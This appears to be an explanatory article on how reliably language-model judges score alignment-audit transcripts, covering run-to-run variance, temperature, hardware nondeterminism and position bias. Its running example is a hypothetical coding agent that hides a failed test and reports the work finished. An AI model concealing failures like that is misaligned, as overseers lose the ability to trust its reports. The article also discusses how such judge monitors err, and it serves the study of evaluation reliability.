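# Run-to-run variance and test–retest reliability of language-model judge scores

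## What does it mean for a judge score to be reliable?

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to read a record of another model's behaviour and return a score or a verdict. Alignment audits test whether a model deceives its users, flatters them, sabotages work or otherwise acts against the intentions of the people it serves. They depend on judges because one audit can produce hundreds of long conversations, more than a team can easily read closely. But a judge may give the same conversation a different score when it reads it again under the same instructions. The less a judge's scores vary across such repeated readings, the more reliable they are.

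Some important safety assessments rely on judge scores. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used its auditing tool Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Some of the resulting comparisons involve small differences. In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the model as "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior", based on its automated audit. To interpret a slight difference, a reader needs to know how much the scores would have changed if the judge had scored the same material again.

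### From a scenario to an audit metric

A Petri audit starts from a seed instruction, a short text in which a researcher describes what to probe. An auditor model improvises the rest. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains Petri, explains in *Petri Concepts* that the auditor writes the audited model's standing instructions, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools, so no real code runs. The judge reads the transcript, the stored record of this interaction, only once it is complete. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 built-in dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy, and the judge scores the transcript on each from 1 to 10, with a written justification that cites particular messages.

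*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool of the same name that measures one behaviour in depth, in four stages. A model works out what the chosen behaviour involves, writes scenarios meant to provoke it, and plays them out against the audited model. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

Published results usually give an audit metric, a figure that summarises many transcripts. Often it is a mean score. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers ran 181 seed instructions with two different auditor models, producing 362 transcripts per audited model. Three judges each scored every transcript once, which gave 1,086 scores per audited model. The main alternative to a mean is the share of transcripts that score at or above some threshold. Gupta and colleagues call this the elicitation rate and set the threshold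 at 7. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 sets it at 6 for evaluation awareness, where the model treats a situation as a test and lets this shape what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the card's figure of 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models.

### One transcript, five scores

Suppose a coding agent runs a test that fails, then tells the user that the work is finished without mentioning the failure. A judge scores the concealment on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers then collect four more independent judgments of the same stored transcript, using the same judge, prompt and settings. Each such judgment is called a repeat. The five scores are 6, 7, 7, 5 and 7.

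The mean is 6.4. The squared distances from the mean add up to 3.2, and dividing by four (one fewer than the number of scores) gives a variance of 0.8, or a standard deviation of about 0.9. This estimates the judge's run-to-run variance on this transcript. With a threshold of 7, three of the five repeats flag the transcript and two do not, so the result of an audit that judges each transcript only once would be close to a coin toss here, even though the variance looks modest on a ten-point scale. The agent's conduct was identical every time, so all of the variation came from the judge, in part because a language model draws its answer at random from a set of probabilities.

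Averaging the five scores does not obviously settle the verdict either, since the mean of 6.4 is below the threshold while most of the individual scores are above it. Over many transcripts, upward and downward noise tends to cancel in a mean score, but it need not cancel in an elicitation rate. If this transcript is flagged in three out of five runs over the long run, it adds an average of 0.6 to the count of flagged transcripts, whereas applying the threshold to its average score would add nothing.

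Classical test theory, which statisticians developed for examinations and psychological tests in the early twentieth century, has a standard way of writing this down. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives it as observed score equals true score plus error. For transcript $t$ and repeat $r$:

$$X_{tr} = \mu_t + \varepsilon_{tr}$$

$X_{tr}$ is the score the judge returns. $\mu_t$ is the transcript's expected score under this judge, which the average score would approach as the number of repeats grew. $\varepsilon_{tr}$ is the noise on one repeat, which averages zero by definition. In the example, 6.4 is the best available estimate of $\mu_t$, and the noise on the five repeats was roughly −0.4, +0.6, +0.6, −1.4 and +0.6.

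The textbook name for $\mu_t$, "true score", invites a mistake. It is true only in the sense that this judge, with this prompt, gives that score on average. Whether the concealment deserves a 6.4 is a separate matter, and answering it means splitting the expected score again:

$$\mu_t = \tau_t + b_t$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the true severity of the behaviour, the score that correctly applying the scoring instructions would give, and $b_t$ is the judge's systematic error on that transcript. If careful experts agree that the concealment merits an 8, then $b_t$ is about −1.6.

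Repeats help with only one of these terms. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the repeats are independent, the average of $k$ repeats has noise variance $\sigma^2/k$. With $\sigma^2$ at 0.8, the standard deviation of the average falls from 0.9 for one judgment to 0.4 for five and 0.09 for a hundred. The average settles more and more tightly on 6.4, and the right answer is still 8. The expected squared error of the average shows how little there is to gain:

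$$b_t^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k} = 2.56 + \frac{0.8}{k}$$

That is 3.36 for one judgment and 2.72 for five. An unlimited number of further repeats would only bring it down to 2.56.

Systematic errors of this relative size do occur. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges each scored 977 Brazilian practice exam essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference score and the harshest 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points on the same essays. Most of the judges met a conventional standard of self-consistency with a single reading. Sunkavalli writes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". The offsets may differ in size for audit transcripts, but averaging repeated scores would still not remove them.

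Nobody observes $\tau_t$ directly. Anyone can check in the transcript whether the test failed and whether the agent mentioned it, but whether leaving it out is a 7 or an 8 depends on the wording of the scoring instructions and on people agreeing about how to apply them. Researchers therefore use an observable substitute, either labels from human readers or test cases constructed to have a known answer.

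### Agreeing with itself, agreeing with others, being right

Test–retest reliability is how closely a judge's scores for a set of transcripts agree with its own scores on a second run. It reflects the size of $\varepsilon$ and is easy to check because it requires no human labels or second judge, but the lack of any outside comparison also limits what it can establish. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) matches practitioners' questions about a judge to the quantities that answer them. It notes that agreement across repeated samples at one prompt measures only the noise in how the model generates its answer. Such agreement doesn't show whether the judge's decisions would stay the same if its instructions were reworded, or whether they are correct.

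Agreement between judges concerns whether two judges have the same $\mu_t$. Suppose a second judge scores the concealment transcript five times and returns 8, 8, 8, 7 and 8. Its scores vary less than the original judge's and average 7.8 rather than 6.4, and it flags the transcript every time. Both judges are reasonably consistent across repeats, but swapping one for the other could change the elicitation rate without any change in the audited model. The auditor needs repeated scores from both judges to see this clearly. In the Petri 2.0 data, each judge scored each transcript once, so if two judges differ by two points on a transcript, those scores alone cannot show whether the judges differ in $\mu_t$ or the gap comes from run-to-run variation.

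A score is valid if it measures the behaviour it is meant to measure, and a large $b_t$ undermines validity. Agreement among judges does not rule out a large $b_t$ because, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, two judges can share a bias. The scores therefore have to be checked against something other than another judge. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and found that the scores from Claude Opus 4.1, their best judge, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. That is good evidence that the judge puts transcripts in roughly the right order, but a constant offset does not change a rank correlation. A judge that scored everything two points too low would have the same correlation but give a much lower elicitation rate at a threshold of 7. (The Bloom researchers also compared low, middle and high scores directly, and found the best agreement at the two ends of the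 scale.) Similar correlations can also hide large differences between judges. Sunkavalli's twelve judges all had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, despite the 219-point spread.

Systematic error can be measured directly when the correct verdicts are known in advance. Zhu built 210 short science answers that each contained a known subset of ten required points, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge which points were present. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge credited 10.4% of the absent points and missed 0.1% of the present ones. Such one-sided errors raise the judge's expected score, and averaging repeated runs would not remove the excess.

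The extreme case is a judge that always answers 5. Its run-to-run variance is zero, but its scores carry no information about what it reads. It gives the same score to the agent that hid the failed test and to an agent that reported the failure promptly, and its elicitation rate at a threshold of 7 is zero for every model. In the notation above, $\mu_t$ is always 5, so the systematic error $b_t = 5 - \tau_t$ cancels every real difference between transcripts.

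A judge can repeat its scores almost perfectly and still measure poorly. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340, and LLaMA-3-8B scored 23 points too high on average. Disagreement among the humans does not explain the low correlations, because the human raters correlated with one another at 0.967. Both models are weak judges by 2026 standards, and the answers came from a tiny model, so these results are little evidence of how often a frontier judge fails this way.

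Self-agreement is still necessary. A sufficiently noisy judge cannot be trusted on any single transcript, even if its errors average to zero. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* warns that the noisier scores of weaker judges "can swamp real differences" between audited models.

Comparing models instead of relying on their absolute scores can remove some systematic error. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends this because judges are reasonably consistent within one set of scoring instructions. If the offset $b_t$ is the same for every transcript, it cancels when one model's mean is subtracted from another's, but the offset often varies. On three of the four sets of English essays that Sunkavalli tested, the judges' offset changed with the quality of the essay. A judge that favours text from its own model family would also have different offsets for different audited models, so the bias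 would remain after subtraction.

### Judging again and running again

"Running it again" can mean several things in an audit, and they measure different kinds of variation.

| What the researcher repeats | What stays fixed | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment of a stored transcript | The scenario and the whole conversation | The judge's score |
| The scenario | The scenario description | The simulated user, the tool results, the audited model's behaviour, the judge's score |
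| The whole suite | The description of the behaviour and the settings | The scenarios as well, and everything that follows from them |

Petri supports both re-judging and re-running. Meridian Labs explains that a user can rescore a stored log without running the auditor or the audited model again. The separate "epochs" setting runs each scenario several times and averages the scores by default.

Only re-judging isolates the judge. When a researcher re-runs a scenario, each pass yields a new transcript $T$ with its own expected score, and the variance of the resulting scores has two parts:

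$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \operatorname{Var}(\mu_T) + \operatorname{E}[\sigma_T^2]$$

The first part comes from differences between the transcripts, and the second from the judge's noise within each one. Suppose the researchers re-run the failed-test scenario five times. The agent conceals the failure in three runs and admits it in two, and the scores are 7, 1, 6, 2 and 7. Their variance is 8.3. If the judge's noise variance is still 0.8, it accounts for about a tenth of the total, and most of the rest comes from the agent's inconsistency in admitting the failure.

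Gupta and colleagues had judges score each of 50 stored transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably. In a separate test, the researchers ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores varied most for scenarios with middling averages, where small differences in the interaction could change how the audited model behaved.

"Test–retest" is ambiguous because the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter uses it both for re-running a model and for re-scoring the same outputs. An auditor who treats the spread across re-runs as the judge's noise will attribute variation in the audited model's behaviour to the judge. The opposite mistake is probably more dangerous. Five matching scores on one stored transcript can look like strong evidence about the agent, even though they all come from a single occasion on which it hid a failed test.

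## Why does the same judge give the same transcript different scores?

Much of a judge's run-to-run variance comes from randomness in how a language model chooses its words. Researchers can often reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Rounding in the computers that run the model can also change the output, even when the randomness is off.

### How a judge draws its score

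A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a number. Before each token, the model computes a value called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, with higher logits for likelier continuations. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the logits, which gives the most likely tokens more of the probability, and a temperature above 1 does the reverse. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$, so at that setting software instead takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

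An easier form to use by hand starts from the probabilities at temperature 1. If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. At temperature 0.5, this means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one.

Suppose the judge is about to write its score, and at temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.25 for a 6, 0.50 for a 7 and 0.25 for an 8. The mean is 7 and the variance is 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.71. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The variance falls to 1/3 and the standard deviation to 0.58. At temperature 0 the judge always returns a 7, so the standard deviation is 0. In this example, halving the temperature reduces the standard deviation by less than a fifth, and most of the reduction comes between temperatures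 0.5 and 0.

The mean stays at 7 throughout because this example is symmetrical. Now take a judge with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 on the same three scores:

| Temperature | Chance of a 6 | Chance of a 7 | Chance of an 8 | Mean score | Standard deviation | Chance of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 6.85 | 0.79 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 36% | 18% | 6.72 | 0.75 | 54% |
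| 0.1 | 79% | 21% | 1% | 6.22 | 0.43 | 21% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.00 | 0 | 0% |

Lowering the temperature reduces the noise, but it also changes the expected score $\mu_t$. With a threshold of 7, the judge flags this transcript in 60% of repeats at temperature 1 and never flags it at temperature 0. Two audits that run the same judge model at different temperatures are therefore using slightly different judges, and their elicitation rates may differ for that reason alone.

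Temperature matters much less when the judge assigns nearly all of the probability to one score. If a coding agent promptly reports a failed test, the judge may assign 99% of the probability to a score of 1 for concealment, and it will return that score almost every time at temperature 1 as well as at zero. This may be one reason some judges, such as Claude Sonnet 4 in the test by Gupta and colleagues, almost never change their scores.

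### When the explanation comes first

Many judges write an explanation before they give a score, and they sample each token of that explanation. The model computes each token from the text so far, so an early difference can change everything after it. For the agent that hid a failed test, the judge's explanation may begin by calling the omission concealment in one repeat and an oversight in another. The rest of each explanation will tend to agree with its opening. By the time the judge writes the score, the score may be nearly certain within each repeat, even though the two repeats give scores two points apart.

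As with re-run scenarios, the variance of the score $X$ has two parts, here one within each explanation $R$ and one between explanations:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(X \mid R)] + \operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[X \mid R])$$

Suppose the judge writes a "concealment" explanation in 60% of repeats, then gives a 7 with probability 0.9 and a 6 with probability 0.1. In the other 40%, it writes an "oversight" explanation, then gives a 5 with probability 0.9 and a 6 with probability 0.1. The variance among scores that follow the same explanation is 0.09. The expected scores for the two explanations are 6.9 and 5.1, and this difference adds a variance of 0.78. About nine tenths of the total variance of 0.87 therefore comes from which explanation the judge writes.

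This limits a popular way of reducing sampling noise. Some providers return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, so a researcher can multiply each possible score by its probability and add up the results, instead of using the single score drawn. (A score of 10 may begin with the same token as a score of 1, so the calculation sometimes needs the next token too.) For a judge that answers with only a number, one call gives the expected score with no sampling noise. In the symmetrical example above, it would give 7.0 every time, whereas a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.71. For a judge that writes an explanation first, one call gives only the expected score *for that explanation*, which is 6.9 or 5.1. This removes the variance of 0.09 within explanations but leaves the variance of 0.78 between them. The researcher still has to collect several explanations to learn that the judge's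 overall average is about 6.2.

An auditor could drop the explanation to make the probabilities more informative, but this may make the scores less accurate. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions. Without a reference solution, its average error was 0.185 of the available marks when it returned only a mark, and 0.108 when the prompt told it to reason step by step. With the official solution in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning reduced the error from 0.112 to 0.066. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that reasons before every answer, had an error of 0.103 without the solution but 0.125 with it, which was worse than DeepSeek-V3.2 returning only a mark (0.112). In most of these conditions, removing the reasoning just to reduce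 noise doesn't seem worth the loss of accuracy.

### What temperature does in tests

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, tested how temperature affects a judge's scores for sycophancy. They had a model rewrite neutral answers in steps to be more or less flattering. They took ten answers each from the most sycophantic, neutral and least sycophantic levels, and had the judge score each answer five times at each temperature. The standard deviation of the five scores, averaged over the 30 answers, was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

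The noise varied widely between answers. At temperature 0.5 the median standard deviation was still zero, so the judge gave more than half of the answers the same score all five times. The average was 0.59, so the standard deviations of the remaining answers must have averaged at least 1.26. Even at temperature 1 the median was only 0.45, about the value produced when one or two of the five scores differ from the others by a point. An average run-to-run variance can therefore describe hardly any individual items well.

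Despite the extra noise, the rank correlation between the judge's mean scores and the true level of sycophancy stayed almost the same, at 0.88, 0.89 and 0.88. The test's design made this likely. Bohacek and colleagues averaged five scores per answer before computing the correlation, which more than halves the standard deviation of the noise. They also used three levels of sycophancy so far apart that a point of noise rarely puts a neutral answer above an extravagantly flattering one. An auditor who scores each transcript once, and whose transcripts differ only slightly, shouldn't expect the ranking to be as accurate.

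The effect of temperature also depends on the judge. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, ran five models ten times each at temperatures 0 and 1 on questions and answers from a company's chatbot. The judges wrote their reasoning and then scored relevance, accuracy and completeness from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a few answers 0 for accuracy on some runs and 1 on others, but at temperature 0 the variation in its scores almost disappeared. Scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also varied clearly less at temperature 0. Scores from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied about as much at both temperatures, and Haiku's completeness scores varied more at temperature 0. Every model's mean scores were nearly the same at both temperatures, so the kind of shift shown in the table above was small or cancelled out in this data.

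It's not clear why the Claude models varied so much at temperature zero. Lau suggests "deeper architectural or decoding-level differences" but did not test this. The variance might come from rounding differences that grow over a long explanation, or from the software that extracts the scores. Lau noticed that judges sometimes departed from the required output format, and the extraction program then recorded wrong or invalid scores even when the judges' actual scores were similar. An auditor who sees unexpected variance should probably read some of the raw outputs before attributing it to the model.

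Pass/fail verdicts and comparisons also tend to vary more at higher temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

Two other studies seem to contradict this. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called SAGE, in which a judge compares six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. SAGE measures instability by the share of pairs on which the two orders lead to incompatible verdicts, and by the number of verdicts that would have to change before the judge's preferences formed a consistent ranking. Neither measure changed much when the researchers raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. On the harder set of answers, the share of incompatible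 pairs stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and between 0.405 and 0.415 for the larger Qwen3-30B.

Yeadon and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-V3.2 marked without a reference solution, its average error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. They concluded that temperature is not a meaningful source of variance in this kind of marking.

These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Bohacek and colleagues and Lau measured how far the scores of one item spread over repeats, while Yeadon and colleagues measured an average over 1,151 answers. If the noise on each item is independent and has a standard deviation of one point, the noise on the mean of $N$ items has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$ points. This is 0.03 points for 1,151 items and 0.05 for the 362 transcripts per model in Anthropic's Petri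 2.0 comparison. Individual marks could therefore change a good deal from run to run while the average barely changed, so an average error is not enough to support the conclusion about variance.

SAGE also averages over many questions, and its measures mostly reflect things other than sampling noise, such as the order of the answers. A judge that always preferred whichever answer came first would be incompatible on every pair at every temperature. Feng and colleagues repeated 800 comparisons 20 times each and estimated that a single judgment has at most a 3% chance of differing from the most common verdict on its pair. If that holds for Qwen3-4B, noise in the two judgments of a pair could make about 6% of pairs incompatible, compared with the 38% they observed. Most of the instability must then come from the order of the answers, which temperature does little to change.

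In an audit, running the judge at temperature 1 is probably acceptable for a mean score over several hundred transcripts. It is much riskier for a claim about one transcript. The risk for an elicitation rate is in between, because noise averages out over transcripts but the choice of temperature can still shift the expected rate.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so in principle the judge should return the same text every time, but hosted models often don't. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) configured five hosted models to be deterministic and ran each ten times on eight tasks. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and none of the models consistently gave the same outputs.

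The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Each logit is the result of a huge number of additions, and doing them in a different order will usually change it very slightly.

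Thinking Machines Lab rejects a common explanation for why the order of addition differs between runs, which is that graphics processors do many calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish. The lab quotes a version of this explanation from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one processor and got exactly the same result every time. They also point out that a language model normally generates text without using the operations in which finishing order matters.

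They blame batching instead. A server processes requests from many customers in batches because this is much more efficient. The software divides each long sum among the processor's cores in a way that depends partly on the size of the batch, so the same request can go through a different sequence of additions at a busy moment than at a quiet one. The server would give the same answer if it received exactly the same batch again, but an auditor can't control who else is sending requests.

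To test this, Thinking Machines Lab sent the open model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The engineers then replaced the operations whose order of addition depended on batch size with versions that always add in the same order, a property they call batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batching was the main cause, at least on this server. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues don't contradict this, since they compared different processors, numbers of processors and batch sizes, and did not repeat runs under one fixed setup.

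A tiny change in the logits alters the text only where two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example where "know" had a probability of 49.75% in one run, ahead of "have" at 43.91%. In another run, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. For a judge, the near-tie might be between a 6 and a 7. It might also be between two words near the start of the explanation, in which case the explanations differ from there on and the final scores can differ by more than a point.

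Long reasoning gives a judge more chances to reach a near-tie between tokens, and Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens were often especially close in reasoning models. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 500 maths problems under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The text diverged on more than 90% of the problems with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, and on 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. But different text often led to the same answer, and the standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 combinations was about one percentage point with bfloat16. On a much harder set of only 30 problems, it was about nine points.

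Yeadon and colleagues name routing in mixture-of-experts models as another possible source of variation at temperature zero. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token through just a few of them. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference may send the token to a different expert, which changes the logits far more than the rounding did. If a server limits how many tokens each expert can process at once, other customers' requests may also affect the routing. However, routing does not always add randomness of its own. Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, gave identical answers once the additions no longer depended on batch size.

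The resulting changes in score can be small. In the sycophancy test by Bohacek and colleagues, the standard deviation at temperature zero averaged 0.07. This is about what would result if four or five of the 30 answers each had one score that differed by one point from their other four, and the remaining answers each got the same score every time.

At higher temperatures, rounding probably matters little compared with sampling. Yuan and colleagues argue that 16-bit numbers add noticeable variance even when the model samples at random, but the spread they found between set-ups is no larger than sampling alone could produce. With 16 runs on each of 30 problems, for instance, average accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.9 percentage points between set-ups, and random sampling could account for up to 2.3.

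### What identical output costs

An auditor who runs an open-weight judge on their own server can remove most or all of the remaining variation by using deterministic software, which runs more slowly. When Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short outputs from Qwen3-8B, the ordinary software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a deterministic version with a better attention operation took 42.

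LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster implementation in SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. In one test, 50 trials under varying batch conditions gave as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode slowed inference by about 34% on average. In September 2025, it did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

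The alternative is more precise arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues report that using 32-bit numbers instead of bfloat16 doubles the memory and time a model needs. They propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with 32-bit numbers throughout. Outputs can still diverge because higher precision makes rounding less likely to decide a near-tie, but the order of addition can still vary.

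These methods require control over the server, so an auditor who pays a model developer for judgments generally can't use them. Even a deterministic server is only guaranteed to give the same output on the same hardware and software, so results may change after an upgrade, just as a hosted model's results may change over days.

SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed with each request, a number that fixes the outcome of the random draws. The same input and seed then give the same output even at temperature 1. An auditor could judge each transcript with five different seeds, see how far the scores spread, and publish the seeds so that another team with the same set-up could reproduce all five judgments exactly. The auditor can therefore make the scores reproducible without setting the temperature to zero and losing information about the judge's uncertainty.

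### A safety evaluation that did not set the temperature

In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, the Japan AI Safety Institute's open-source evaluation code, which uses a language model to grade answers as pass or fail. The code did not set a temperature or a seed, so the model provider applied its default temperature of 1.0 without notice. Verdicts on items near the pass/fail boundary then changed between identical runs. Disagreement on a single item reached about 50% over 20 runs, which is no better than chance.

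Setting the temperature to zero reduced the problem but did not remove it. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three tiers of model and five sampling configurations. One or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict, even when the model could choose only its most likely token at each step. One would expect this from near-ties and rounding. The sample was very small and included only borderline items, so the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary item would flip. But the problem does occur in code that a government institute wrote for safety evaluations, and nobody could have spotted it from a single run. Tamba warns that evaluations reporting single verdicts without any measure of disagreement "can present noise as a safety property".

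Some models don't let users set the temperature. According to Tamba, Anthropic deprecated the setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Yeadon and colleagues note that DeepSeek-Reasoner does not accept it. Auditors therefore need to check the provider's documentation for the exact version of the judge they plan to use. Without the setting, they can measure sampling noise by scoring the same transcript repeatedly and reduce it by averaging the scores, but they can't eliminate it.

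### What temperature zero hides

Suppose a judge puts 51% of the probability on a 6 and 49% on a 7. At temperature 1, about half of the repeats flag the transcript at a threshold of 7. Five repeats would show both scores 94% of the time, and the auditor would learn that this is a borderline case. At temperature zero, barring a rounding difference, all five repeats return a 6. The run-to-run variance is then zero, and the auditor can't tell this transcript from one on which the judge puts 99% of the probability on a 6.

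A low temperature above zero does little to make the scores consistent in a near-tie like this. At 0.1 the split is still 60–40. At around 0.01 it reaches 98–2, but then repeated runs almost always give the same score, which hides the judge's uncertainty much as a temperature of zero does.

The effect on an elicitation rate can be large. If 100 transcripts all had this 51–49 split, a judge would flag about 49 of them at temperature 1 and none at temperature 0. If a small change in the prompt's wording moved the split to 49–51, the judge would flag about 51 at temperature 1 and all 100 at temperature 0. Real audits contain a mix of clear and borderline transcripts, so the errors would partly cancel, but they may not cancel equally for two audited models.

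Rounding may occasionally reveal a near-tie at temperature zero, but it's unreliable because whether the verdict flips then depends on server load, which is unrelated to the 51–49 odds. Repeats that an auditor runs within a few minutes may also share similar conditions. If so, they are not independent, and the formula $\sigma^2/k$ would understate the noise in an average of $k$ repeats.

When a judge writes its explanation before its score, greedy decoding may not give the score that sampling would give most often. Suppose the most likely first word has a probability of 40% and leads to the "oversight" explanation and a 5. Two other first words have a probability of 30% each, and both lead to the "concealment" explanation and a 7. At temperature 1, the judge gives a 7 in 60% of repeats, but at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely first word and so gives a 5.

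Temperature zero can still make sense when an auditor can run only one judgment per transcript, since it makes a single score less noisy for many judges. When the auditor can run several, sampling at a temperature above zero seems better. For benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend running the model several times at a temperature above zero and reporting the mean with error bars. They recommend greedy decoding only for single runs, and then with 32-bit numbers.

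## Does the order in which material is shown change the score?

An order effect is a change in score or verdict caused only by the order in which the judge is shown the material. Repeating a judgment can't reveal this effect, because every repeat uses the same prompt and therefore the same order.

### Which of two answers comes first

Some judges compare two items and choose which is better, more honest, or more realistic, instead of scoring one item on a scale. A judge has a position bias if it tends to choose the item shown first, or the one shown second. The cause is not well understood. One possible reason is that a language model processes text from left to right, so it can use the first item when processing the second, but not the reverse.

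Norman, Rivera and Hughes collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges at temperature zero for *Reliability without Validity*. The judges compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks and, in the tests of consistency and bias, saw each pair in both orders. Sixteen also repeated their judgments three to five times. Test–retest reliability, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences. It averaged 0.911 on JudgeBench, a set of harder questions where one answer is objectively correct.

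Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest reliability on MT-Bench, at 0.992. It also had the largest position bias of the 21 judges, at 0.192, where zero would mean that the first answer wins half the time. Its verdict changed with the order of the answers on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs, although its reliability on JudgeBench was still 0.979.

(The bias figure is hard to square with the 18.9%. If a judge always picks a winner, a departure of 0.192 from an even split means that at least 38% of its verdicts change with the order. Ties may explain part of the gap, but the share of changed verdicts is probably the safer figure.)

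A judge that favors the first answer can look reliable because test–retest reliability compares repeats that show the answers in the same order. If the judge picks the first answer whenever the two are close in quality, it picks the same answer on every repeat, and the bias counts as agreement. In the notation used earlier, the order effect is part of the systematic error $b_t$ and adds nothing to the noise $\varepsilon$.

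Most of the judges changed their verdicts with the order much less often than Qwen 3 8B did. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 3.8% of MT-Bench pairs and 2.2% of JudgeBench pairs. Norman and colleagues switched off the judges' built-in reasoning where they could, though two Gemini Pro models kept a small reasoning allowance and two other models had no restriction. The results may not hold for judges that reason at length before they answer.

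A verdict that changes after a swap isn't always an order effect, because a noisy judge would sometimes have changed it anyway. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separated the two by sending each of 439 comparisons twice in one order and once in the other. For Qwen3.8-27B, the swap changed about 15% of verdicts and plain repetition changed about 9%, which leaves 6 in 100 for the order. This subtraction slightly understates the effect, since a chance change can undo a change that the order made. If the order changes a share $q$ of verdicts and chance independently changes a share $r$, the difference is

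$$q(1-r) + (1-q)r - r = q(1-2r)$$

so the true figure for Qwen3.8-27B would be about 7 in 100.

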